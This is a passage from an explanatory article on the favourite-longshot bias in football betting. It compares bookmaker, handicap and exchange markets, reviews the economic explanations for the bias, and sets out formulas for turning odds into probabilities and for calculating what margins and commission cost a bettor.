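Average returns on the handicap bets did not improve as the chance of a full win rose. Bets with about a 26% chance lost 3.5% on average, and those with about a 48% chance lost 4.1%. Returns on home, draw and away bets did improve, from a loss of 9.4% to a loss of 6.1% at the same two probabilities. The handicap bets showed weak evidence of the opposite bias. After adjustment for league, season and handicap type, those most likely to win in full paid back about two percentage points less than the least likely ones.

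This comparison is uneven because a handicap bet with a 26% chance of a full win is much less risky than a home, draw or away bet with the same chance of winning. Four-fifths of the handicap odds were between 1.77 and 2.08. At such odds, the chance of a full win can be this low only because the bet often wins in half or returns part of the stake. A typical bet on the weaker team with a handicap ending in .25 wins in full 28% of the time and in half another 29% of the time. Its payback has a standard deviation of about 0.84 per unit staked, compared with about 1.6 for a home, draw or away bet with a 26% chance. The handicap market therefore contains hardly any bets as risky as those that lose most in the home, draw and away market.

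*Returns on Complex Bets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2024) found that handicap bets tend to be the worst value when no refund is possible and the best when a full refund is possible.

### The same longshots on a betting exchange

A betting exchange allows a better comparison, because its customers can back the same home wins, draws and away wins at similarly long odds. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied the last prices traded before kick-off on Betfair in 200,622 matches from 2022 to 2024. Whelan normalised the prices into probabilities, subtracted each probability from the outcome (1 if the result happened, 0 if not), and tested whether the errors depended on the probability.

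The slope was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.003, and a joint test of the slope and intercept found no statistically significant bias. The bookmaker figures in the table above imply a slope of roughly 0.1, since the error rises from almost two points below zero for longshots to three points above it for strong favourites. The two data sets cover different seasons, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

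Longshots were still worse value for many of the exchange's customers. A customer can accept an offer already on the screen or post one and wait for somebody else to accept it. In the 152,102 matches where Whelan could identify both sides, those who accepted offers lost 2.5% on average after commission, while those who posted them gained 0.6%. The losses from accepting offers were largest on longshots, partly because Betfair allows only certain steps between prices, and these grow from 0.01 at odds of 1.30 to 0.50 at odds just above 10. The gap between the two sides' prices is therefore a larger share of a longshot's odds, although the midpoint between them is about right.

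### Bettors who like risk or misjudge small chances

The oldest explanations of the bias concern bettors' tastes and mistakes. Some bettors may accept a worse average return for the chance of a big win, and others may overestimate small chances, treating 5% as if it were 10%. Economists developed both ideas mainly for pari-mutuel betting, in which the operator pools the stakes, takes a cut and divides the rest among the winners. In this system, more money on a longshot automatically lowers its odds.

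Bettors' tastes and mistakes can explain why a bookmaker's odds on outsiders are too low only if something also stops bookmakers from undercutting each other. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of winning and a bookmaker needs 3% of stakes to cover costs and a normal profit. The highest odds it can offer are then 9.70. Keen backers of outsiders might accept 8.00, which would leave the bookmaker with 20% of their stakes on average. But a rival could attract all of them at 8.50 and still keep 15%, and another could offer 9.00. Competition would push the odds up to 9.70 however much bettors liked outsiders. Hegarty and Whelan (2023) make this argument in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*.

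Under that premise, a taste for risk can explain why the bias appears in bets on the winner but not in Asian handicap bets. Moskowitz and Vasudevan proposed this explanation for American football and basketball, where they found the same pattern. Hegarty and Whelan object that Asian handicap bets vary widely in their chance of a full win, yet the riskier ones don't have lower returns. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the odds on these bets are so similar.

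Betting on Betfair provides better evidence against a general inability to judge small chances. Losses on longshots there grew as matches went on. About 87 minutes in, customers who accepted the tenth of offers with the lowest probabilities were losing around 70% of their stakes. Bets made 15 minutes in showed no comparable losses. Whelan suggests that emotion and haste distort judgement late in a game, and argues that a permanent failure to understand small chances would also show up before kick-off. However, exchange customers may judge chances better than soft bookmakers' customers do.

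### Bookmakers protecting themselves from insiders

The economist Hyun Song Shin focused on the bookmaker in two papers from 1991 and 1992. Some customers may know the result in advance, for example because they have bribed a player. The bookmaker can't identify them, so it has to lower the odds for everyone to cover the losses they cause.

A simple calculation shows why insider betting might lead bookmakers to set larger margins on longshots. In this example, insiders stake 2 of every 100 units and always back the winner, while other customers divide their money in proportion to the true chances. At fair odds, a 10% outsider pays 10.00, so insiders win 18 units from the bookmaker when it wins, an average of 1.8 per match. A 70% favourite pays 1.43, so insiders win less than 1 unit when it wins and 0.6 on average. The other customers stake about 69 units on the favourite but only about 10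 on the outsider. To recover its losses on each result, the bookmaker therefore needs a far larger margin on the outsider.

Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, went back to the two models and found little support for insiders as the cause. The 1991 model has a single bookmaker and two teams, and assumes that ordinary bettors' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, whatever the truth. Its solution for the odds is

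favourite's odds / longshot's odds = √((1 − p)/p)

where p is the favourite's chance. For a 70% favourite the ratio is 0.65, compared with 0.43 if both bets had the same margin, so the model does produce a bias. But the share of insiders does not appear in the formula. Insiders lower both odds by the same proportion, and the bias comes from disagreement among everyone else.

When Whelan more realistically assumed that ordinary bettors' estimates were within six percentage points of the truth, raising insiders' share of the money from zero to 10% changed the ratio for a 60% favourite only from 0.682 to 0.685. Even at 5%, the bookmaker made a profit only on matches where the favourite had more than an 85% chance of winning.

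Shin's 1992 model, whose formula many now use to remove margins from odds, links the bias to insiders. But it matches the losses on extreme longshots at a realistic booksum only if insiders provide at least 10% of the money. It also assumes that other bettors ignore the odds, but they evidently respond to what a bet costs. Whelan points out that betting outside the racecourses doubled within a year of Britain replacing a duty on bettors with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001.

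The comparison between markets also casts doubt on this explanation. If fear of insiders caused the bias, the bias should be at least as strong where informed bettors are welcome, as they are at sharp bookmakers. The handicap market has too few longshots to test this, but the exchange has plenty, and its prices are unbiased.

### Bookmakers who dislike risk

Competition removes the bias only if bookmakers care solely about their average profit. In *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, Whelan (2022) models a competitive market where bookmakers also dislike variation in profits. In his model, bettors disagree about the chances but are right on average, and they bet only when their own estimate makes the odds worth taking.

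In a hypothetical contest without draws, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. At fair odds of 1.25 and 5.00, half of them would back each side. A 5% margin cuts the odds to 1.19 and 4.75. Bettors now back the favourite only if their estimate is above 84.2%, and the longshot only if it is below 78.9%. About 29% of potential bettors choose the favourite, 44% choose the longshot, and the rest don't bet.

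As a result, for every 100 potential bettors with one unit each, the bookmaker gains about 39 units if the favourite wins and loses about 136 if the longshot does. The average profit is still 5% of stakes, but a bookmaker who dislikes risk will lower the longshot's odds and raise the favourite's to make profits from the two results more equal. Whelan calculated the odds that would make them identical. With estimates within five points of the truth and the same 5% margin, these are 1.23 for the favourite and 4.18 for the longshot. Average paybacks are then 0.98 on the favourite and 0.84 on the longshot, a gap similar to the one in football.

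A rival bookmaker could attract people who bet on longshots by offering slightly better odds, but Whelan calculates that the extra profit would not make up for the extra risk.

This explanation can account for both markets. Handicap bets are close to even chances, so a margin discourages bets on both sides about equally and leaves the bookmaker less exposed. Hegarty and Whelan add that sharp bookmakers seem fairly indifferent to the risk on single matches, while soft ones try to limit it. But the model treats each match separately, and a large bookmaker takes bets on thousands of matches, so much of the risk averages out. More recently, Whelan and Hegarty (2026) stress in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* that bookmakers try to maximise profits rather than minimise risk.

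### Bettors who disagree and bookmakers who don't compete

The model in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* does not depend on a dislike of risk. Bettors again disagree but are right on average. This time, a single bookmaker who knows the true chances sets the odds.

Suppose a favourite has a 70% chance and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds of 1.43 on the favourite and 3.33 on the longshot, half of the bettors back each side. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, only the 11% of bettors who put the favourite's chance above about 78% still back it, while 33% still back the longshot. Longshot backers are less sensitive to the odds because the same ten-point error is a much larger proportion of a small chance. The most optimistic of them believe the longshot has a 40% chance rather than 30%, so they would accept odds a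 quarter below the fair ones, whereas the favourite's most optimistic backers would accept odds only an eighth below.

A profit-maximising bookmaker therefore takes a larger margin on longshots. Let c be the bookmaker's cost per unit staked and d the largest error in bettors' estimates. At odds D, bettors with estimates above 1/D will bet, so the number of bets is proportional to p + d − 1/D. Expected profit is proportional to

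(1 − c − pD) × (p + d − 1/D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = √((1 − c)/(p(p + d)))

average payback = pD = √((1 − c)p/(p + d))

The payback rises with p, which is the favourite-longshot bias. With costs of 2% and errors of up to six points, the payback is about 0.81 for a 12% chance and 0.95 for a 66% chance. The actual figures for the lowest and highest tenths were 0.83 and 0.98. This simple version somewhat overstates the losses on favourites, but with only modest disagreement it reproduces the way losses on longshots grow faster as the chance falls.

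Hegarty and Whelan argue that a model with one bookmaker can describe football betting, even though there are dozens, because soft bookmakers compete mainly through marketing. Comparison sites show who has the best odds, but bookmakers sharply limit the stakes of customers who always take them, or close their accounts. Sharp bookmakers offer better value but have no licence in most European countries, so bettors usually have to reach them through brokers.

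Some of the evidence for weak competition is circular. Hegarty and Whelan cite the high profits on longshots as a sign that bookmakers don't compete for those bets, but the theory is meant to explain those profits. The difference in margins is better evidence. The formula gives a loss of 6.5% for an even chance with no refund, while handicap bets lost 3.6% on average. Refunds explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

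The lack of bias in the handicap market is a weaker test of competition, because even with a single bookmaker, the formula implies that a bet with a 45% chance would pay back only one point less than a bet with a 55% chance. The exchange provides stronger support. It has real longshots, customers are free to offer better odds on them, and the bias in prices disappears.

That result doesn't show which kind of bettor makes the bias possible at soft bookmakers. Either disagreement among bettors or a taste for risk can explain why there is a bias there but none in the handicap market, provided that soft bookmakers don't undercut each other. Hegarty and Whelan's best evidence for disagreement is that bettors often lose less on draws than on equally unlikely wins. Their model predicts this because bettors who disagree about which team will win can still agree about the chance of a draw. The football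 data don't rule out that some bettors also like long odds.

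## Turning odds into probabilities

A forecaster who wants probabilities from bookmakers' odds has to decide how much of the margin belongs to each result, whatever makes bookmakers overprice longshots. The odds alone don't determine this, because a football match has six unknowns: three true probabilities and three margins. The three odds, plus the rule that the probabilities sum to 1, give only four equations. Every conversion method therefore adds an assumption about how the margin varies with the odds.

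In the formulas below, r is the raw implied probability of a result, B is the booksum and p is the estimated probability. The table applies five methods to the example match, with odds of 1.30, 5.50 and 10.00. The last column gives the average loss on an away-win bet if the estimate is right.

| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Fair odds on away win | Loss on away win at 10.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
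| Proportional (normalised) | 73.2% | 17.3% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 4.9% |
| Shin | 74.7% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 11.6 | 13.7% |
| Power | 75.5% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 11.8 | 15.4% |
| Additive | 75.2% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 12.1 | 17.0% |
| Equal standard error | 75.9% | 16.2% | 7.9% | 12.6 | 20.8% |

The home-win estimate rises from 73.2% to 75.9%. The away-win estimate falls by only 1.6 points, but that is a sixth of its value and enough to change whether a bet is worth making. Someone who finds odds of 11.00 on the visitors elsewhere would gain 5% on average if the first row is right and lose 13% if the last row is.

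### Proportional and additive methods

The proportional method is the normalising used so far:

p = r/B

It assumes the same margin on every result, which the favourite-longshot bias contradicts.

The additive method assumes instead that every raw implied probability is too high by the same number of percentage points:

p = r − (B − 1)/3

In the example match, this method subtracts 1.7 percentage points from each result's probability. The average loss on a bet is then proportional to its odds, at 2.2% for the home win, 9.4% for the draw and 17.0% for the away win. The lines that Kaunitz and colleagues fitted for home and away wins support something close to this method, because they are almost exactly equivalent to subtracting a constant.

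The subtraction fails for extreme longshots. At odds of 1.04, 15.00 and 81.00, the additive method gives the outsider a probability of −0.1%.

### Shin's method

Shin's method comes from the 1992 model described earlier, in which a share z of the money belongs to insiders who know the result. Each of the other bettors is certain that one particular result will happen, and the share of them backing each result equals its true probability. If a result with probability p happens, the bookmaker therefore pays out on z + (1 − z)p of the money staked. The bookmaker sets the odds that maximise expected profit for a given booksum, and the model then assumes that this profit is zero. The odds satisfy

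(1 − z) × p² + z × p = r²/B

For any z, the equation has one positive solution:

p = (√(z² + 4(1 − z) × r²/B) − z) / (2(1 − z))

A computer tries different values of z until the three probabilities sum to 1. In the example match, z is about 0.026.

Because the model assumes bookmakers make no profit, it attributes their whole margin to losses against insiders, so the 2.6% figure does not show that insiders staked 2.6% of the money. If all three results are equally likely, the equation reduces to z = (B − 1)/2, which is half the overround. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, calculated z for 84,230 European matches and found a correlation of 0.99 with the overround. On average, z was 0.035 and the overround 0.069, again a ratio of about one to two. Whelan also worked out the odds in hypothetical markets without insiders, and the formula still gave positive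 values of z.

Goto and colleagues prove that odds in Shin's model approach fair odds as the share of insiders falls. They infer that low-margin odds should be less accurate because fewer informed people have bet, but they found no significant sign of this. The inference is also doubtful, since the bookmaker in Shin's model already knows the true probabilities and learns nothing from insiders. Whelan's objection is stronger, but it undermines z as a measure of insider betting more than it undermines the probabilities. A forecaster only needs the formula to take more margin off longshots, in about the right proportion.

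### The power method

The power method raises every raw implied probability to the same power:

p = r^k

The exponent k is the value that makes the three probabilities sum to 1, here about 1.073. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and small numbers shrink by a larger proportion than big ones. The adjusted probability of a home win is 98% of its raw implied probability, compared with 85% for an away win.

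Under the power method, the average loss at decimal odds D is roughly (k − 1) × ln D. In the example match, doubling the odds therefore adds about five percentage points to the loss, whereas under the additive method it doubles the loss. The power method isn't based on a theory of bookmakers or bettors, but it can't produce a negative probability.

### The equal-standard-error method

Goto and colleagues propose treating each raw implied probability as if it were a share estimated from a sample of bets. A share r estimated from n bets has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). They assume that n is proportional to r, in which case r cancels out and the standard error is proportional to √(1 − r). The method then lowers all three raw implied probabilities by the same number of standard errors:

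p = r − c × √(1 − r)

c = (B − 1) / (sum of √(1 − r) over the three results)

In the example match, the square roots are 0.48, 0.90 and 0.95, and c is 0.0219. The method takes 1.1 points off the home win, 2.0 off the draw and 2.1 off the away win. This is close to the additive method, but it takes less off a strong favourite and more off the other two results.

The assumption about n comes from the idea that bookmakers want the same profit whatever the result, which requires stakes to be proportional to the raw implied probabilities. Whelan argues that most of the evidence is against it. In a study by Flepp, Nüesch and Frank, which Whelan cites, bettors overwhelmingly backed more than 2.5 goals in a match rather than fewer, and bookmakers accepted the resulting risk. The standard error is also only an analogy, because a bet is not an observation of the match. The case for the method therefore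 depends on how well it forecasts.

Like the additive method, it can give negative probabilities. Goto and colleagues switch to the proportional method when that happens, which was in fewer than 0.1% of their matches. The switch can give an outsider a higher probability than one with slightly shorter odds. The outsider at 81.00 goes from −0.6% to 1.2%, while a slightly shorter-priced outsider could get a probability just above zero.

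### A check against known losses

The losses that Hegarty and Whelan measured allow a rough comparison of the five assumptions. The example here is a match with normalised probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14% and an overround of 6.9%, the average in their data. The 63% and 14% are the average probabilities for the highest and lowest tenths of their bets.

| Method | Implied loss on the 63% favourite | Implied loss on the 14% outsider |
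|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Shin | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| Power | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| Additive | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Equal standard error | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| Measured loss, by tenth of bets | 2% | 17% |

The equal-standard-error method comes closest at both ends. But the lowest tenth mixes moderate and extreme outsiders, so its average loss is probably a little higher than the loss on a typical 14% outsider. That would slightly favour the additive and power methods.

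### The comparison on 90,014 matches

Goto and colleagues compared all the methods except the additive one on 90,014 football matches from the 2012 to 2024 seasons. They used the odds of five bookmakers and scored the resulting probabilities by log loss. They tested both the version of Shin's method described above and a closed-form version, based on formulas by Kizildemir, Akin and Alkan (2025) that need no trial and error. The closed-form version they tested calculates a separate z for each result.

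| Bookmaker | Proportional | Shin | Closed-form Shin | Power | Equal standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet365 | 1.00372 | 1.00336 | 1.00362 | 1.00334 | 1.00341 |
| Bet&Win | 1.00417 | 1.00356 | 1.00368 | 1.00350 | 1.00349 |
| Interwetten | 1.00575 | 1.00477 | 1.00479 | 1.00455 | 1.00449 |
| Pinnacle | 1.00449 | 1.00432 | 1.00430 | 1.00431 | 1.00428 |
| William Hill | 1.00425 | 1.00360 | 1.00404 | 1.00349 | 1.00359 |

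The proportional method came last at every bookmaker. The equal-standard-error method was best at Bet&Win, Interwetten and Pinnacle, and the power method was best at Bet365 and William Hill. Shin's original method also beat the equal-standard-error method at Bet365. Goto and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but several are tiny. At Bet&Win, the equal-standard-error method beat the power method by 0.00001. Averaged over the five bookmakers, the power method beat the equal-standard-error method by about the same amount, so these results give no practical reason to prefer either.

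Goto and colleagues also measured the bias at each bookmaker by raising the raw implied probabilities to a single exponent, fitted to past results, and then normalising them. An exponent of 1 means the proportional method is right, and a higher exponent means a stronger favourite-longshot bias. The exponents were 1.06 at Pinnacle, 1.08 at Bet365, 1.12 at Bet&Win and William Hill, and 1.15 at Interwetten.

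The benefit of correcting for the bias follows the same order. The best method improved on the proportional one by 0.0002 at the sharp bookmaker Pinnacle, 0.0004 at Bet365, 0.0007 at Bet&Win, 0.0008 at William Hill and 0.0013 at Interwetten.

With the fitted exponents, the three powers summed to between 0.95 and 0.98 on average before normalising. Goto and colleagues take this as evidence against the power method, which assumes a sum of exactly 1. Sums below 1 also mean that the power method generally uses a smaller exponent than the fitted one, so it corrects too little.

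### Too few draws

All four methods that correct for the bias overcorrected for draws, predicting fewer than occurred. The shortfall was statistically significant for all four at Bet365, for all but Shin's original method at Bet&Win and Interwetten, and only for the closed-form version at Pinnacle and William Hill. The proportional method's predicted total did not differ significantly from the actual number of draws at any of the five bookmakers.

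This is because a draw rarely has much more than a 30% chance, so a formula that uses only the odds treats it as a moderate longshot. In the balanced match between Tottenham and Aston Villa, the equal-standard-error method lowers the draw from 27.4% to 26.8% and raises both teams' chances. Half a percentage point is hard to notice in one match, but over 90,014 matches it adds up to about 450 draws, roughly three times the standard deviation of the total number of draws.

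Goto and colleagues suggest that the favourite-longshot bias is weaker for draws than for wins, and Hegarty and Whelan's data are consistent with this. After adjustment for league and season, bets on draws paid back about 2.5 percentage points more than bets on home wins with similar normalised probabilities, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Deschamps and Gergaud, in an earlier study of English football, found the reverse bias for draws.

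Spanish odds show the same pattern. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, converted seven bookmakers' odds for ten seasons of La Liga, Spain's top division, into probabilities. Normalising tended to give draws a higher probability than Shin's method, which gave a higher probability to the more likely winner.

Even if the proportional method gives the right total number of draws, its draw probabilities could be too high in one-sided matches and too low in balanced ones. Goto and colleagues propose fitting one exponent for draws and another for wins, but have not tested this.

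### Why the gains are small

Log loss is the average logarithm of the fair odds on the result that happened, so a score can be converted back into typical fair odds on that result. Averaged over the five bookmakers, the proportional method scores 1.00448, equivalent to odds of 2.730, and the power method scores 1.00384, equivalent to odds of 2.729.

The difference is tiny partly because most matches have no extreme longshot, and partly because longshots seldom win, so misjudging one rarely affects the score much. If the equal-standard-error probabilities for the example match were exactly right, using the proportional ones instead would raise the average log loss by only 0.002, although it would overstate the probability of an away win by a fifth. Even if every match were this one-sided, it would take about 3,400 matches for the difference to reach two standard errors. One league season has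 a few hundred matches, so it can't show which method is better.

The choice matters more to a bettor, whose expected return on a longshot depends on its probability alone. It also matters at high margins. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) reports that one of eight bookmakers forecast English league matches clearly worse than the others. That bookmaker's average overround was about 0.13. Vovk and Zhdanov give two possible reasons. A bookmaker with a large margin has less need for accurate odds, and normalising is less precise when there is more margin to remove.

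Odds of 1.22 for a home win, 5.00 for a draw and 9.00 for an away win illustrate the second reason. Their overround is 0.13. The proportional method gives the away win a probability of 9.8%, and the equal-standard-error method gives it 5.7%, which correspond to fair odds of 10.2 and 17.7. For the home win, the estimates are 72.5% and 79.5%. Careful calculation can't remove this uncertainty, because the methods rest on different assumptions about how the bookmaker spread the margin across the three outcomes.

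### Judging a model against the odds

Researchers who compare their own model with the odds usually normalise the odds first. This makes the odds slightly easier to beat, especially if they come from a soft bookmaker. A model that copied Interwetten's odds and applied a better margin correction would beat the normalised odds by 0.0013 in log loss without using any other information about the matches.

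Such a gap is small compared with the difference between good and bad models, but not compared with the narrow leads that some studies report. In the World Cup test described earlier, the best language model had a log loss 0.002 lower than the normalised closing odds. A better conversion might have removed part of that lead. The same may be true of the tiny improvement that Whelan found from adding Elo ratings to the odds. Log losses from different studies are also directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. Wheatcroft uses base 2, which makes every log loss 1.44 times as large as with the natural logarithm.

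The choice of conversion method can reverse a study's conclusion. Economists use odds to measure how uncertain a match was, for example when testing whether close contests attract more spectators. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that normalising gives biased probabilities, and that the results of normalising, Shin's method and regression differed enough to lead to contradictory conclusions about uncertainty.

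### Methods fitted to past results

The formulas above need only the odds of one match. A forecaster with a record of odds and results can estimate the correction instead of assuming it, as with the straight lines that Kaunitz and colleagues fitted or the single exponent.

Goto and colleagues tested two standard regressions that take all three odds as inputs and have many more parameters than a single exponent. Multinomial logistic regression estimates separate effects for each result, while ordered logistic regression places the draw between the two wins. The single exponent did best, with a log loss of 1.0024 to 1.0040 depending on the bookmaker, compared with 1.0047 to 1.0060 for the multinomial model and 1.0064 to 1.0077 for the ordered one. The extra parameters did help with draws. The single exponent predicted significantly too few draws at four of the five bookmakers, while neither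 regression predicted significantly too many or too few at any of them.

These scores don't show whether fitting is worthwhile, because they evidently come from different matches than the simple formulas' scores, or from matches treated differently. At William Hill, the single exponent scored 1.00239, better than any formula in the table above. At Bet365 it scored 1.00375, slightly worse than normalising. That couldn't happen on the matches used to fit the exponent, because an exponent of 1 is the same as normalising, so the best-fitting exponent would do at least as well. Egidi and colleagues cite a 2014 comparison by Štrumbelj in which Shin's method did better than both normalising and regression.

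Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, fitted corrections to Bet365's home-win odds. They had 6,840 matches from each of two leagues, England's Premier League and La Liga, covering 18 seasons. Their basic model is

ln(true p/(1 − true p)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability from the odds. If p is unbiased, a is 0 and b is 1. For normalised probabilities, they estimated a at 0.068 and b at 1.021 in England, and 0.115 and 1.094 in Spain. The fitted equations turn a normalised 70% into about 72% in England and 74% in Spain. Shin's 70% needs almost no correction in England and becomes 72% in Spain.

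Koning and Zijm conclude that Shin's method is unbiased in England and that both Shin's method and normalising underrate favourites in Spain. The English conclusion is fragile. In the basic model, they could not reject either method at their chosen 1% significance level. They rejected normalising only after adding the home team's recent form and whether the match was at a weekend, neither of which had a significant effect. The p-values were then 0.007 for normalising and 0.035 for Shin's method, a small difference on which to prefer Shin's method. The Spanish conclusion is firmer, because they clearly rejected both methods when they used a more flexible curve.

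The difference between the two leagues and the spread of exponents between bookmakers are both reasons not to borrow a correction from elsewhere. In the example match, the away win has a probability of 8.6% with Pinnacle's exponent of 1.06 and 7.4% with Interwetten's 1.15. A correction also goes out of date when a bookmaker changes its margin. For example, the intercepts of Kaunitz and colleagues would correct odds with a booksum of 1.02 by far too much.

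### Which odds and which method

Choosing suitable odds can make the choice of formula matter less. The closing prices of a sharp bookmaker or a busy betting exchange are a good starting point, because closing odds contain the latest information and a low booksum leaves less margin to allocate. At Pinnacle, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.0002. On Betfair, Whelan found no significant bias in normalised prices, so the proportional method is the natural choice, as correcting for a bias that isn't there would introduce one.

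If only soft bookmakers' odds are available, the average closing odds across many of them are better for estimating probabilities than the highest odds, which may be promotions. The highest odds on the three results can also come from different bookmakers, so their booksum can be below 1, which leaves no margin to remove. In that case, Lindstrøm's free R package *implied* stops with an error.

For these average odds, the power method is a sensible default. It forecasts about as well as the equal-standard-error method and still works for extreme longshots. Shin's method is nearly as good. If draws are the main interest, the better choices are the proportional method or, with many thousands of past matches from the same source, a fitted correction that treats draws separately.

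Asian handicap odds, which lack the favourite-longshot bias, avoid the problem for some matches. If the handicap is half a goal, a bet on the stronger team pays out only if that team wins the match, so normalising the two odds gives its chance of winning directly.

Lindstrøm's package includes all five formulas, and *Gambling Odds To Outcome probabilities Conversion (goto_conversion)* provides the equal-standard-error method in Python, so it is easy to repeat an analysis with a second method. This is worthwhile whenever the conclusion depends on longshots or on a difference of less than about 0.002 in log loss.

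## What margins and fees cost a bettor

A bettor who estimates probabilities more accurately than the bookmaker can still lose money, because every bet carries a charge. Bookmakers build this charge into their odds, while exchanges and prediction markets add a commission or fee.

### The break-even probability

A bet makes money on average only if the true probability is higher than the raw implied probability. If an outcome has a 50% chance, its fair odds are 2.00, but a bookmaker who wants a 5% margin offers 1.90. At those odds, a bettor has to win 52.6% of such bets (1/1.90) to break even.

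Suppose the bookmaker believes a result has a 50% chance and offers odds of 1.90, but a forecaster knows the true chance is 52%. The forecaster's bet would still lose 1.2% of the stake on average (0.52 × 1.90 − 1 = −0.012).

More generally, a bookmaker who estimates a probability of q and takes a margin of m offers odds of (1 − m)/q. If the true probability is p, then

expected return = (1 − m) × p/q − 1

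With a 5% margin, a bettor profits on average only if an outcome's true probability is at least 5.3% higher, in relative terms, than the probability implied by the odds after removing the margin. If the implied probability is 50%, the true probability must be above 52.6%, and if it is 20%, the true probability must be above 21.1%.

A forecaster who correctly puts a result at 52.6% when the bookmaker puts it at 50% only breaks even at odds of 1.90. Their log loss is 0.0014 lower than the bookmaker's on average, a lead that looks small in a forecasting contest but is larger than some of those in the previous section. The same average lead would be more profitable if it came from a few large disagreements with the bookmaker. If it came entirely from one match in ten, the true probability in those matches would be about 58%, and betting on them alone at the same odds would make an average profit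 of about 11% of the amount staked.

### Why average losses exceed the quoted margin

The margin in the example match is 4.9%, but bookmakers take a larger share of stakes on longshots than on favourites. The table shows the estimated cost of each bet, based on the power method's probabilities.

| Bet | Odds | Estimated probability | Break-even probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.30 | 75.5% | 76.9% | 2% |
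| Draw | 5.50 | 16.1% | 18.2% | 12% |
| Away win | 10.00 | 8.5% | 10.0% | 15% |

The simple average of the three losses is almost 10%, twice the quoted margin, because the quoted margin gives the home win 73% of the weight.

To break even on either team, a bettor needs its true chance of winning to be about 1.5 percentage points higher than the estimate. That is a relative increase of 2% for the home side but 18% for the visitors, so a bet on the visitors is worth making only if the bookmaker has badly underestimated their chances.

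The 84,230 European matches that Hegarty and Whelan studied show the same discrepancy on a smaller scale. The odds implied an average loss of 6.5%, but equal stakes on every result would have lost 7.8%. Between 2011/12 and 2021/22, the implied loss fell from 7.5% to 5.6% and the actual loss from 9.2% to 7.5%, perhaps because of stronger competition in the betting market.

The actual loss was higher in all eleven seasons, though by only 0.2 points in 2019/20. Chance alone could move one season's result by about half a point. Hegarty and Whelan also sorted the matches into twenty groups by quoted margin, and actual losses were higher in all but the group with the lowest margins.

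How much bettors actually lose depends on how they divide their money among the possible bets. Hegarty and Whelan think an equal split is a reasonable starting assumption. They cite Moskowitz and Vasudevan, who found roughly equal numbers of bets at all levels of win probability in American sports. This is indirect evidence for football, and it concerns the number of bets rather than the sums staked. If football bettors stake more on favourites, their losses are closer to the quoted margin.

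The quoted margin is still useful for comparing bookmakers. Whelan and Hegarty (2025), in *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets*, recommend calculating it.

### Taking the best of several prices

Bookmakers disagree about probabilities and spread their margins differently, so a bettor with several accounts can take the highest odds on each result. In this made-up example, bookmaker A offers the odds used so far.

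| Bookmaker | Home win | Draw | Away win | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 5.50 | 10.00 | 4.9% |
| B | 1.33 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 5.9% |
| C | 1.28 | 5.75 | 10.50 | 4.8% |
| Best odds | 1.33 | 5.75 | 10.50 | 2.1% |

No single bookmaker has a margin below 4.8%, but combining the best odds on each result reduces the margin to 2.1%. The bookmaker with the highest margin offers the best odds on the favourite. If the power method's probabilities are right, a bet on the home win at 1.33 roughly breaks even on average, while a bet on the away win at 10.50 still loses about 11%. Comparing prices can therefore cancel the small margin on a favourite much more easily than the large one on an outsider.

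Each additional bookmaker account reduces the margin by less than the one before. Suppose the average margin is 6.5% and bookmakers' odds vary independently around their average, with a standard deviation of 2%. Taking the best of two prices would cut the margin to about 5.4%, the best of five to 4.3%, the best of ten to 3.6% and the best of thirty to 2.7%. Real bookmakers copy each other, so the benefit of many accounts is probably smaller.

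A bettor also can't bet as much as they like at the best price, because it is often one of the promotions with low maximum stakes mentioned earlier. An unusually high price is sometimes a sign that the bookmaker knows something the others don't.

### Commission on a betting exchange

An exchange has narrower margins but charges for winning. At decimal odds D, a successful bet makes a profit of D − 1 per unit staked, and the exchange keeps a share c of it. The bet wins with probability p, so the average cost is p × c × (D − 1). At fair odds, where D is 1/p, this simplifies to

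cost per unit staked = c × (1 − p)

A 2% commission costs 0.5% of the stake on a 75% favourite and 1.8% on a 10% outsider. The outsider costs more because a winning bet on it makes a much larger profit relative to the stake.

Commission is easy to include in the odds, since only the profit shrinks:

odds after commission = 1 + (1 − c) × (D − 1)

A 2% commission on winnings reduces odds of 2.00 to 1.98 and raises the break-even probability from 50% to 50.5%. Whelan gives Betfair's prices for Germany against Italy in March 2025 as 1.93 on Germany, 3.9 on the draw and 4.3 on Italy. Their margin is 0.7%. Commission reduces the odds to 1.91, 3.84 and 4.23 and raises the margin to 1.9%.

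Betfair used to charge a basic commission of 5%, with discounts for people who bet a lot. Its rivals Betdaq and Matchbook charged a flat 2%, and Betfair has since moved to that rate. Betfair also takes 20% of a customer's net profits above £25,000 a year and 40% above £100,000. If each rate applies only to the profit above its threshold, someone who makes £150,000 in a year pays £35,000. Its rivals don't charge this, but Betfair still has about 90% of exchange betting. Whelan suggests that successful bettors stay because they can place large bets there without moving the price much.

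### Who gains and who loses on Betfair

Exchange customers can back a result or lay it, which means betting against it. As described earlier, customers who accepted offers just before kick-off lost 2.5% on average, while those who posted them gained 0.6%. Commission lowered both returns by about one percentage point, from a loss of about 1.5% and a gain of about 1.6%.

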